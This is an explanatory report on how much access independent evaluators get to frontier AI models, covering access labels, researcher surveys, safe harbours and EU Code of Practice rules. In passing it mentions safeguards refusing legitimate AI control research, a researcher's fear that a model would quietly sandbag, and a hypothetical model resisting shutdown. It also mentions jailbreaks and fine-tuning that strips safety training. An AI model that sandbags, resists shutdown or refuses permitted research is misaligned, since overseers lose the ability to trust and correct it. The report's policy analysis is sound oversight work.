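# Measuring the Access Independent Researchers Have to Frontier AI Models

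## What access means and what a scale of it has to measure

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually keep a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) private and let customers use it only through a website or a programming interface (API). An independent evaluator, a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices, can therefore examine such a model only as far as the developer permits. The developer decides which version the evaluator may query, what documents it may read, how long it has, which employees it may question and what it may publish. An access arrangement is the full set of these terms for one outside party and one developer over a stated period.

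Access arrangements differ widely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing*, partly from their own experience in the field, that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and the few with more worked under contracts whose terms were rarely public. Reports that outsiders have tested a model are hard to interpret without knowing what the testers could reach, which is why there is interest in a scale of access.

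### Who asks for access

Academic researchers mostly work through the public interface, studying problems such as discrimination, leaks of private data and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Contracted evaluators, such as the non-profit organisations METR and Apollo Research, often test models before release for dangerous capabilities or a tendency to deceive. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release and have found safety problems that developers then fixed.

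Auditors check whether a company's statements about safety are true and whether its practices meet a standard, so they need interviews and records of the company's decisions as much as access to the model. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices and systems for weeks or months, can watch staff make some of those decisions.

The best level of access depends on the research question. An evaluator trying to find the full extent of a model's knowledge of weapons wants every safeguard turned off. Someone testing whether the developer would notice a criminal who splits a harmful task across several accounts needs an ordinary account, because special treatment would spoil the test.

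### The objects of access

A pre-release version lets an evaluator find a danger before the public is exposed to it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that the commercial product is also a poor substitute for measuring capabilities, because its safeguards can mask what the model can do and its query limits can leave the sample too small. Some evaluators also want checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to see how a capability developed.

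When a model declines a question about growing a pathogen, an evaluator with access only to the ordinary version may be unable to tell whether the model can't answer or is refusing to. A helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, will answer if it can. An evaluator who can switch off the safety classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers, learns how much of the protection comes from them and how much from the model itself. The raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer, may show that the model had the answer but did not give it. Developers often hide this text from ordinary users or show them only a summary.

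Token probabilities save work. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token before drawing one. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at all, because 1 − 0.999ⁿ reaches 0.95 at n ≈ 2,995. An interface that returns the probability of any text the evaluator supplies makes most of those tries unnecessary. The log-probability of an answer with tokens t₁ to tₖ is the sum

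log P(answer | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

and one pass through the model yields every term. With a model that reasons first, the figure holds only for one particular chain of thought, so the evaluator still has to sample several.

Fine-tuning is further training, often on a small set of examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An evaluator can use the same method to look for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

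Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input. Gradients show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result. An attack algorithm can use gradients to improve a prompt step by step, and it often produces gibberish-like strings that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Activations can supply evidence that a fault is absent, which outputs rarely do. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor with only outputs can collect conversations in which the model did not pander to conservatives or liberals, but one with activations can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against political pandering than the conversations are.

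Researchers can also be given access to materials and people around the model. Training data let them check whether the model has already seen a test's questions. Logs record what users asked and which tools the model called, so an investigator can reconstruct an incident. With internal test reports, outsiders can focus on what the developer has not covered. A developer that will not share them may instead offer an attestation, a formal statement that something the evaluator could not check is true. OpenAI, for example, attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The developer's staff can help because they know how to get the best performance out of their model. After METR audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach.

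### Black, grey, white and outside the box

Casper and colleagues took three common labels from software testing and security and added a fourth, outside-the-box access. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to activations, gradients and weights, and it includes fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documentation and internal findings. An appendix also includes help from the developer's engineers in this category.

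They tied each label to techniques. Black-box access is enough for standard test sets and hand-written attacks. Attacks guided by token probabilities need grey-box access. Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms need white-box access or what they call "de facto white-box" access, an interface through which an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. They class de facto white-box access as a very light shade of grey-box. But in their comparison it permits every technique that white-box access does except copying the weights, which is not a test. It therefore makes sense to count it as white-box when measuring what an evaluator can find out.

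*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as a minimum. It argues that queries give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, work whatever the system's design, and produce results faithful to its behaviour in practice. This last point depends on the developer keeping the system unchanged. Brundage and colleagues list cases of providers switching to weaker models under heavy load without telling anyone, and of updates invalidating results halfway through an evaluation.

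### One arrangement, several labels

Later authors used the same terms but drew the boundaries differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies them to investigations after an incident. In its running example, a financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has prompts, logs and records of the assistant's tool calls, but no weights, so it has grey-box access. The model's developer has white-box access to the same incident, and a regulator called in afterwards has black-box access. These definitions suit investigations because someone who wants to know what a system did last month needs its records first. Casper and colleagues were concerned with what a model could do, so they defined the levels by access to its internals.

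The table shows where four sets of authors put the same objects.

| Object | Casper and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | not listed | grey-box | black-box | not listed |
| Helpful-only model | not listed | outside-the-box | black-box | not listed |
| Token probabilities | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box | not listed |
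| Fine-tuning | white-box | outside-the-box | grey-box with the evaluator's own data; white-box with its own training objective | not listed |
| All activations | white-box | white-box | white-box | white-box |
| Logs of the system in use | not listed | outside-the-box in one place, grey-box in another | not listed | grey-box |
| Training data | outside-the-box | outside-the-box in one place, white-box in another | a separate dimension, "model information" | white-box |

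The double entries for Brundage and colleagues come from a table and a glossary in the same paper, which disagree.

An evaluator might query a helpful-only model through an API for three weeks, read its raw chain of thought and receive a sample of logs, but see no probabilities, activations or weights. Under the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, the model access is black-box. Under Dehghantanha and Homayoun's, the logs make it grey-box. The table of Brundage and colleagues classes the chain of thought as grey-box and the rest as outside-the-box, and a reader of Casper and colleagues would probably settle on black-box plus outside-the-box. Each label is accurate under its own scheme, so two developers could both announce "grey-box access" when one had shared token probabilities and the other a folder of logs.

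One problem with the labels is that they combine which version of a model an evaluator gets with how deeply the evaluator can look inside it. The two are separate, since an evaluator can have shallow access to a rare version, such as a helpful-only model, or deep access to a common one. It is clearer to use black, grey and white only for depth and to record the version separately. Logs and training data are better left out of these labels, because access to them doesn't depend on access to the model's internals. Whichever labels are used, any comparison between developers should start from the list of objects.

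### Kinds of scale, validity and reliability

The simplest measure is a set of unordered categories, such as "academic", "contractor" and "government" for the type of evaluator. An ordered scale ranks its levels without fixing the distance between them. For example, Charnock and colleagues grade a developer's disclosures as minimal, substantial or comprehensive, but the gap between minimal and substantial may not equal the gap between substantial and comprehensive.

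On a cumulative scale, each level includes all the access in the level below. Black-, grey- and white-box access form such a scale, because anyone who can run a model and inspect all its internals can also read its outputs. Outside-the-box access can't be added as a fourth level, because an auditor can have access to every internal report without being able to query the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, which are also cumulative. A cumulative scale works badly when someone has only part of the access that a level requires. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). If a level requires both items in such a pair, the scale has no place for an investigator who has only one of them.

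A composite index combines several scores into a single number, usually a weighted sum S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose model access, information and time are each scored from 0 to 3 and given a weight of 1. An evaluator with full access to model internals, no documents and almost no time gets 3 + 0 + 0 = 3, the same total as one with modest amounts of everything, who gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. But Charnock and colleagues argue that these aspects do not appear to be substitutable, since a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) is very hard to find from outputs, even with the whole training set. They do allow for some partial trades, such as token probabilities making up for a short test by reducing the number of samples needed. The value of such a trade depends on what the evaluator is looking for, so fixed weights cannot capture it. An access profile avoids this problem by reporting a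 separate score for each dimension.

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the thing its makers want to measure. It has three common forms.

- Content validity concerns coverage. A scale that asks only whether an evaluator had an API, and ignores query limits, changes of version and the length of the test, leaves out much of what determines the result.
- Construct validity concerns whether the score tracks the underlying quality, here the evaluator's power to examine, and not some neighbour of it. A scale that counted the pages a developer handed over would reward bulk.
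- Criterion validity concerns agreement with an outside yardstick. If researchers plant flaws in models, evaluators with higher access scores should find more of them.

Reliability is the degree to which different scorers, or the same scorer at another time, reach the same score from the same facts. Two people grading the three-week arrangement above with the paper by Brundage and colleagues could disagree about the logs only because one used the table and the other the glossary. Raw agreement can also overstate reliability when one label is very common, as black-box is. If two scorers each call 90% of arrangements black-box and the rest deeper, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. An observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 −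 0.82) ≈ 0.44. High reliability also doesn't prove that a measure is valid. Scorers will agree almost perfectly on how many days an evaluator had, but an evaluator who spends a long time testing the wrong version may still find nothing.

### What access is distinct from

Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" to mean disclosure to the public. They note that elsewhere, including in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the word also covers private disclosure to regulators. An evaluator can have deep access even when there is little public disclosure. For example, an evaluator may read an unredacted safety report under a confidentiality agreement and tell the public only that the redactions were reasonable. The access arrangement includes the evaluator's right to publish, but not what the developer publishes about itself.

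Access also does not imply independence. As the energy company Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen had the authority to examine its accounts, but failed to be objective. It earned $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for the audit. In AI, access and independence can conflict, since evaluators often rely on a developer's goodwill for access and sometimes on its money. Casper and colleagues value help from the developer's engineers, but warn that letting a developer influence an audit as it likes would undermine the audit's independence.

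Good access does not guarantee a good evaluation. Casper and colleagues call white-box and outside-the-box access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit. An evaluator who has access to all of a model's gradients but lacks the skill to use them may learn less than a good tester with an API, and outside teams generally have far less computing power and staff than the developer. An access score therefore measures what an evaluator's access allowed it to find, and the quality of the evaluation needs a separate score.

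## What researchers without a contract need and what they get

Researchers without a contract with a developer use its public API or download models whose weights it has released. A scale of access lacks content validity if it omits anything these researchers need. The scale's designers can study those needs by asking researchers and by looking at the access they have used in published work.

### What safety research requires

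*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines both the access researchers need and the access they get. It divides access to a language model into five categories, with 19 items in all.

| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| Sampling | automated prompting; token probabilities; choice of the algorithm that picks each next token |
| Fine-tuning | training on examples; training with the researcher's own loss function (the measure of error that training reduces); reinforcement learning |
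| Inspecting | reading the weights, activations, gradients and the vectors passed between layers; running one's own calculations on them |
| Modifying | changing the weights, activations or vectors; inserting calculations that alter them as the model runs |
| Meta | training data; snapshots from during training; model families; information about design and training |

Inspecting and modifying are separate because a researcher can do one without the other. In an ablation, for example, a researcher sets part of a model to zero and watches how its behaviour changes, without needing to know the original values. A developer could allow this and still keep the weights secret. The steps from black-box to white-box access have no obvious place for this.

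A model family is a set of models that differ in one known respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. Researchers use families to find out what causes a behaviour. Bucknall and Trager cite a team that gave up comparing OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3 because it could not tell whether instruction training was the only difference between them.

They checked which items researchers used in practice by collecting safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, along with relevant papers that cited these. They read the abstracts to remove irrelevant work and coded the remaining 66 papers by hand. The table shows how researchers in each area accessed the models they studied.

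| Research area | Papers | Own organisation's model | API | Downloadable model | Several routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as users want) | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (measuring capabilities and safety) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

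Almost all the papers involved sampling from a model, and nearly three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning one. Interpretability papers used model internals the most, with activations slightly more common than other internals. Company researchers used an internal model in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics used one in only one of 18.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers, whom they chose to cover a range of seniority, research areas and employers. Five held senior posts, five were doctoral students and two were junior researchers. Six worked on alignment, four on evaluations and two on interpretability. Six had university jobs, four worked at AI companies, and two were academics on sabbatical at companies.

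Seven of the 12, all primarily academics, said access influenced which projects they pursued. One wanted to compare fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI's API offered only the first. Eight complained about a lack of information. If a model resists being shut down, for instance, a researcher who can't see the training data does not know whether the model copied the behaviour from an example or generalised from something else.

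Needs varied by research area. Evaluators said they could do a lot with sampling alone if it was cheap and automated, although some also wanted fine-tuning to bring out hidden capabilities. Alignment researchers depended on fine-tuning and model families. Interpretability researchers needed nearly everything, but their methods were then too immature for the largest models, so most worked on small ones and had not yet run into the limits on access. For robustness, Bucknall and Trager listed fine-tuning and gradients among the essentials, based on seven papers and no interviews with specialists.

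The study is good evidence that an access scale should include four things its users asked for: stable versions, clear information about which model they were querying, model families and affordable sampling. The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box don't cover any of these. The "research API" that Bucknall and Trager recommend includes all of them except affordable sampling, along with token probabilities and fine-tuning.

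Bucknall and Trager's study is much weaker evidence about how common each need is, or about what a scale can leave out. The paper count covers only the access researchers managed to get, so it misses projects abandoned for lack of access. The interviews partly correct for this, but there were only 12. Even in a random sample of that size, a need that one researcher in ten has would have at least a 0.9¹² ≈ 28% chance of going unmentioned. This sample was not random, and it included no specialists in social effects or in auditing company practices. The papers were also gathered in April 2023, before developers sold models that reason at length before answering. The study's list of needs has no separate items for the raw chain of thought, safety classifiers or logs of tool calls, but this is little evidence that researchers don't need them now.

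### Unstable versions, missing models and closed accounts

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, covers conditions of use as well as technical access. It draws on interviews with researchers and compares the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection.

They found that most of these developers did not make clear enough which version a researcher was using or keep that version stable. Google and Cohere labelled their model versions well, but the labels did not cover the filters around the models. For example, OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Gemini added text to users' prompts asking for diverse images of people. Someone testing either for bias would have measured the model and the hidden instruction together, and the developer could have changed the instruction without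 changing the model's name.

Researchers also often lacked access to base models, the versions without some of the safety training. Harrington and Vermeulen considered these necessary for judging what a model could do if someone disabled its safeguards. A developer can offer a base model through an API without releasing its weights, so secrecy about the weights does not by itself explain this lack of access.

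Researchers also risked having their accounts suspended. All six developers banned harmful outputs, which red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its flaws) try to produce, so a developer can mistake these researchers for criminals. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most details to protect the researchers, but describes an artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, during an investigation into whether Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. The paper also says that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. Its evidence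 shows that suspensions happened, but not how often.

The legal risk is uncertain. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to access information do not break this law by using it for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think a researcher who gets forbidden text from an ordinary account has arguably only breached the terms of service. But the court did not decide whether the barrier a person crosses has to be technical, and no one had settled how the law applies to jailbreaks. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates a separate risk for researchers who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. A researcher without a legal department may avoid a project because of this uncertainty,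 even if a court would have sided with them.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith research and waives the terms of service that would forbid it. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer an appeal and to restore accounts it has wrongly closed. They wanted both because a company that promises not to sue can still end a project by closing an account.

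In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had that discretion under their policies at the time. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, and each body would have its own API key and answer for any misuse of it. A company unwilling to share the decision about good faith could instead run a transparent appeals process.

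Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals who call themselves researchers would gain nothing if they broke the rules, because protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. This works well for lawsuits but less well for accounts, because a developer has to decide whether to block a dangerous answer before anyone can review the user's conduct. Advance approval is therefore more important for the technical safe harbour than for the legal one. Neither would protect researchers from criminal prosecution, because only governments can offer that protection.

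OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. Three of them then took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), which pointed out that Congress encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

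In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. CyberScoop reported that the framework is meant to extend to AI safety and other work on unintended behaviour, as well as conventional security. These commitments cover most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne's announcement does not mention appeals or the reinstatement of closed accounts. It names Anthropic as a customer, but customers have not necessarily adopted the framework.

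### Public programmes

The main public programmes reduce the cost of ordinary access. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers at academic or other research organisations and some nonprofits can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits. The credits last 12 months and work with any publicly available model. In the *Researcher Access Program application*, applicants give their research question and explain how they plan to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI reopened applications in February 2025 and said it was especially interested in researchers with limited money and institutional support.

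The full $1,000 grant would buy only a limited search for rare failures. Catching a one-in-a-thousand answer takes roughly 3,000 samples, so spending the whole grant on a single question would allow about 33 cents per sample. That may be ample for short answers, but not for long tasks in which the model uses tools.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program* describes free API credits for research on safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority. The credits cover its standard models but not its non-public ones, and applicants get no special exemption. Like OpenAI's programme, it helps with cost but does not provide the base models that researchers told Harrington and Vermeulen they lacked.

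Under its *Early Access Terms* (2024), OpenAI also let safety researchers apply to use forthcoming models, including o3-mini, through the API. They could use this access only for safety research, and OpenAI could review their prompts and end their access. The terms give researchers a pre-release version but don't guarantee enough time to finish a study.

Longpre and colleagues compared developers in March 2024 and found that Google had no researcher access programme for Gemini and no legal safe harbour. Meta had a safe harbour, but it covered only security research and was subject to Meta's discretion. Neither their comparison nor Harrington and Vermeulen's covered xAI.

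More free accounts do not necessarily mean more access for safety research. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a programme that mainly offers 100,000 academics model access, training and support for scientific work. A chemist who uses ChatGPT to plan experiments has access but is not examining the model, so a measure that counted all such accounts would greatly overstate independent scrutiny.

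### Safeguards that block safety research

An account in good standing may still be of little use if safeguards block the research. In mid-2026, some safety researchers said publicly that cyber safeguards were hindering their work on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from models that may not be trustworthy. They had run into the problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and said that the safeguards on its newer Claude Fable 5 blocked a wider range of work. One researcher reported refusals on work with unusual model designs and stopped using Fable for it, partly out of fear that the model would deliberately give worse answers without saying so. Another used about two million tokens on similar work with small models and had no refusals. These reports are anecdotal and conflicting. Earlier messages in a conversation may have triggered some of the refusals, but the researchers could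 not check.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that let organisations apply for looser cyber safeguards. Researchers in the same discussion knew of no equivalent for the safeguards on AI research and development. Anthropic initially offered its less restricted Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, whose partners it had chosen because an attack on their code could be catastrophic. Few safety research groups would qualify by that criterion. A scale therefore needs to record which safeguards apply to an account and whether the researcher has a known way to get them lifted. Giving the same score to two people who can query the same model would be misleading if only one of them has an exemption.

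### What open weights allow

Researchers who download a model's weights avoid many of these problems. They can fine-tune the model, read its activations and change its internals. Their copy stays the same after the developer releases a successor, and no one can suspend their account for prompts they run on their own hardware. Longpre and colleagues cite this protection from suspension as a reason Meta's Llama models are popular among red-teamers. In Bucknall and Trager's sample, 10 of the 18 academic papers relied on downloadable models.

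Open weights may come without the training data, though, and they don't show how people use the model or how a company's filters work in a commercial product. They can also come with conditions. Under Llama 2's licence, users lost their rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. Running or fine-tuning the largest models takes hardware and skill that many groups lack, and one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees could not afford to replace OpenAI's fine-tuning service with an open model.

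The more basic limit is that findings about one model may not hold for another. In 2023 an interviewee wanted to study how models keep track of invented names, such as when a user says that X stands for "sunflowers". GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models the researcher tried were unreliable, so there was little point in looking inside them for the mechanism. Newer open models may do it reliably. But a researcher who wants to know whether a closed product is safe still has to test that product, because full access to a different model is only a partial substitute.

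### Access offered, applied for and obtained

Access offered, access applied for and access obtained are three different quantities. A programme's web page shows only what the developer offers. The number of applications depends on who hears of the offer, who is eligible and who thinks applying is worth the effort. Access obtained means that researchers have a working account, on the model version they need, for long enough to finish the study.

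There is little published evidence about the access researchers actually get. Longpre and colleagues say that applicants without connections may never hear back, and they report a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helps. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were deterred from doing such research at all. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is there a way to apply for OpenAI credits for a hackathon*, one user complained of ignored applications and of acceptance letters with dead links and no credits. The complaint is unverified, but a count of acceptances would not reveal whether accepted applicants received their credits.

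Reports of waiting times also differ. Harrington and Vermeulen reported review periods of about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six weeks at OpenAI in 2024. Arts Incubator's *Apply for the OpenAI Researcher Access Program* says OpenAI reviews applications quarterly, and Granted AI, a directory of grants, adds that credits can take up to four more weeks. If both are right, someone who just misses a review could wait about four months, even if OpenAI decides at once.

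To measure access obtained, a developer or an independent body would have to publish, for each programme and period:

- the number of applications, acceptances, refusals and applications still unanswered, with reasons for the refusals;
- the dates on which researchers applied, received a decision and first had working access;
- the models, credits and exemptions they requested and those they received;
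- suspensions, withdrawn versions and successful appeals during the research.

Suppose 200 people apply, 80 are accepted, 60 get working credits, and 45 finish their study before a suspension or a version change stops them. The acceptance rate is 40%, but only 22.5% of applicants got the access they needed.

Calculations of waiting times have to include unanswered applications. If 40 of 100 applicants get an answer after a median wait of four weeks, and the other 60 have heard nothing after six months, the median wait for all 100 is more than six months. Statisticians call the unanswered cases censored and have standard methods for including them.

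Developers already hold most of these figures. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that developers regularly publish how often, and why, they take action against registered researchers' accounts. The same reports could include application counts and waiting times. Only a survey of eligible researchers could count those who never applied because they expected a refusal or feared losing their accounts.

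## The European rules on access and the three Access Levels built on them

Researchers without a contract have to accept whatever access a developer offers. In the European Union, some evaluators have a stronger claim to access, because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to meet this duty. Developers who sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to giving outside evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues based their three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, on the Code.

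### Who has signed the Code

The Code is voluntary. A developer may comply with the Act by other means, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the *Safety & Security Chapter* would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in the online edition published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation.

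The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on access. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list, but the rules can still be used to assess them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the models of eight developers, including these four, with the Code's requirements for outside evaluation.

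According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was to begin a year later. The Commission could then request information, demand access to a model or order its recall. A measure of access should record these powers separately, because a regulator's right to obtain a model doesn't give academics or contracted evaluators access to it.

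### Access before release

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a model before putting it on the EU market. These evaluators need expertise in the risk being tested, adequate information security and, if they will see commercial secrets, a confidentiality agreement. They must also be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer.

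A developer can skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference between the two models that is likely to make the risk materially worse. The reference model may be one that was on the market before the Code came out, even if no outsider had tested it.

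A developer that searches early but can't find qualified evaluators may also go ahead without them. It then has to treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluators should receive:

- access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients, chains of thought, logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model;
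- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier evaluation results, again as appropriate;
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help, partly to find software bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is.

The list includes white-box access, but the words "as appropriate" leave room for dispute about when a developer must grant it. Developers must also consider the security risks of deeper access and guard against them.

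The Code gives a figure only for time. It offers "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most systemic risks and evaluation methods, so the figure is a strong guideline rather than a fixed minimum for every test. The period also covers preparation and analysis. An evaluator who spent ten days designing tests and then had the model for ten days would have had a 20-day evaluation but only ten days of model access. A scorer needs both numbers to compare arrangements.

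Appendices 3.2 and 3.3 affect access indirectly, through the quality of testing they require. Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art methods and at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If those people could fine-tune the model, an evaluator who can't has not matched them. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of how well safety mitigations hold up under attack, and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks as examples. Neither appendix lists access rights, but an ordinary API account would often be too little for this work.

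### Access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers monitoring once a model is on the market. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The table compares this with the access evaluators should have before release.

| Aspect | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | the model under test and, as appropriate, the version with the fewest mitigations | the most capable version on the market and its counterpart with the fewest mitigations |
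| Chain of thought | as appropriate | wherever available |
| Activations, gradients and logits | as appropriate | not listed |
| Documents and training data | as appropriate | not listed |
| Time | for example, at least 20 business days | no period given |
| Delay to publication | no limit given | normally no more than 30 business days |

After release, evaluators have a firmer claim to a helpful-only model and its chain of thought, because the rules do not qualify that claim with "as appropriate". But the developer chooses the evaluators. It must publish its selection criteria, and it may set stricter criteria for the less restricted versions.

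Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. The promise resembles the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. The limit of 30 business days, about six weeks, is shorter than the 90 days of confidentiality they envisaged. The promise would not help a researcher who uses an ordinary account and whom the developer has not selected.

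The Code also requires each signatory to tell the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, what access and resources its own evaluation team and the outside evaluators had. Signatories must do this before release, and the outside evaluators can send their part directly to the AI Office. The public summary need only include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and mitigations. The AI Office should therefore be able to score many access arrangements that nobody else can.

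### Best practice, state of the art and more innovative

The European Commission defines "appropriate" in the Code's glossary as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer can meet this definition by satisfying one of three standards.

- Best practice is what developers of such models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce the risks.
- The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice.
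- "More innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art. The glossary has no separate entry for them.

Developers can't choose freely among these standards. According to the Code's first recital, an appropriate measure will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On request, a developer must also justify its choice of standard to the AI Office.

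All three standards can change without amending the Code. For example, giving evaluators token probabilities could move from state of the art to best practice if several developers began doing it and came to accept it as the best method. This flexibility suits a law that has to keep up with a fast-moving field, but it complicates measurement over time, because an evaluator with "state-of-the-art access" in 2026 might have had very different access from one with "state-of-the-art access" in 2029.

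### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, one of which is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Under the standard, evaluators should also receive, where relevant, system prompts, information about training, the developer's existing test results and details of known vulnerabilities. They should be able to fine-tune the model if its users can.

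Under AEF-1, whether access is sufficient depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. An ordinary account may be enough to check whether a product refuses requests for malware, but not to show that a model has no hidden backdoor. This is good for validity, since different questions do call for different levels of access. It is less helpful for comparing developers, because an evaluator with a basic account and another with every gradient could both count as having sufficient access. People could also disagree about what is sufficient, especially when an evaluator doesn't yet know what kind of flaw to look for.

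### Three dimensions of access

Charnock and colleagues thought neither the Code nor AEF-1 made clear enough which forms of access a given evaluation needs, so they drew up a taxonomy for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It has three dimensions: model access, model information and evaluation time.

Model access rises from none before release, through black-box and grey-box access, to white-box access. The table of Access Levels below lists most of the items at each step.

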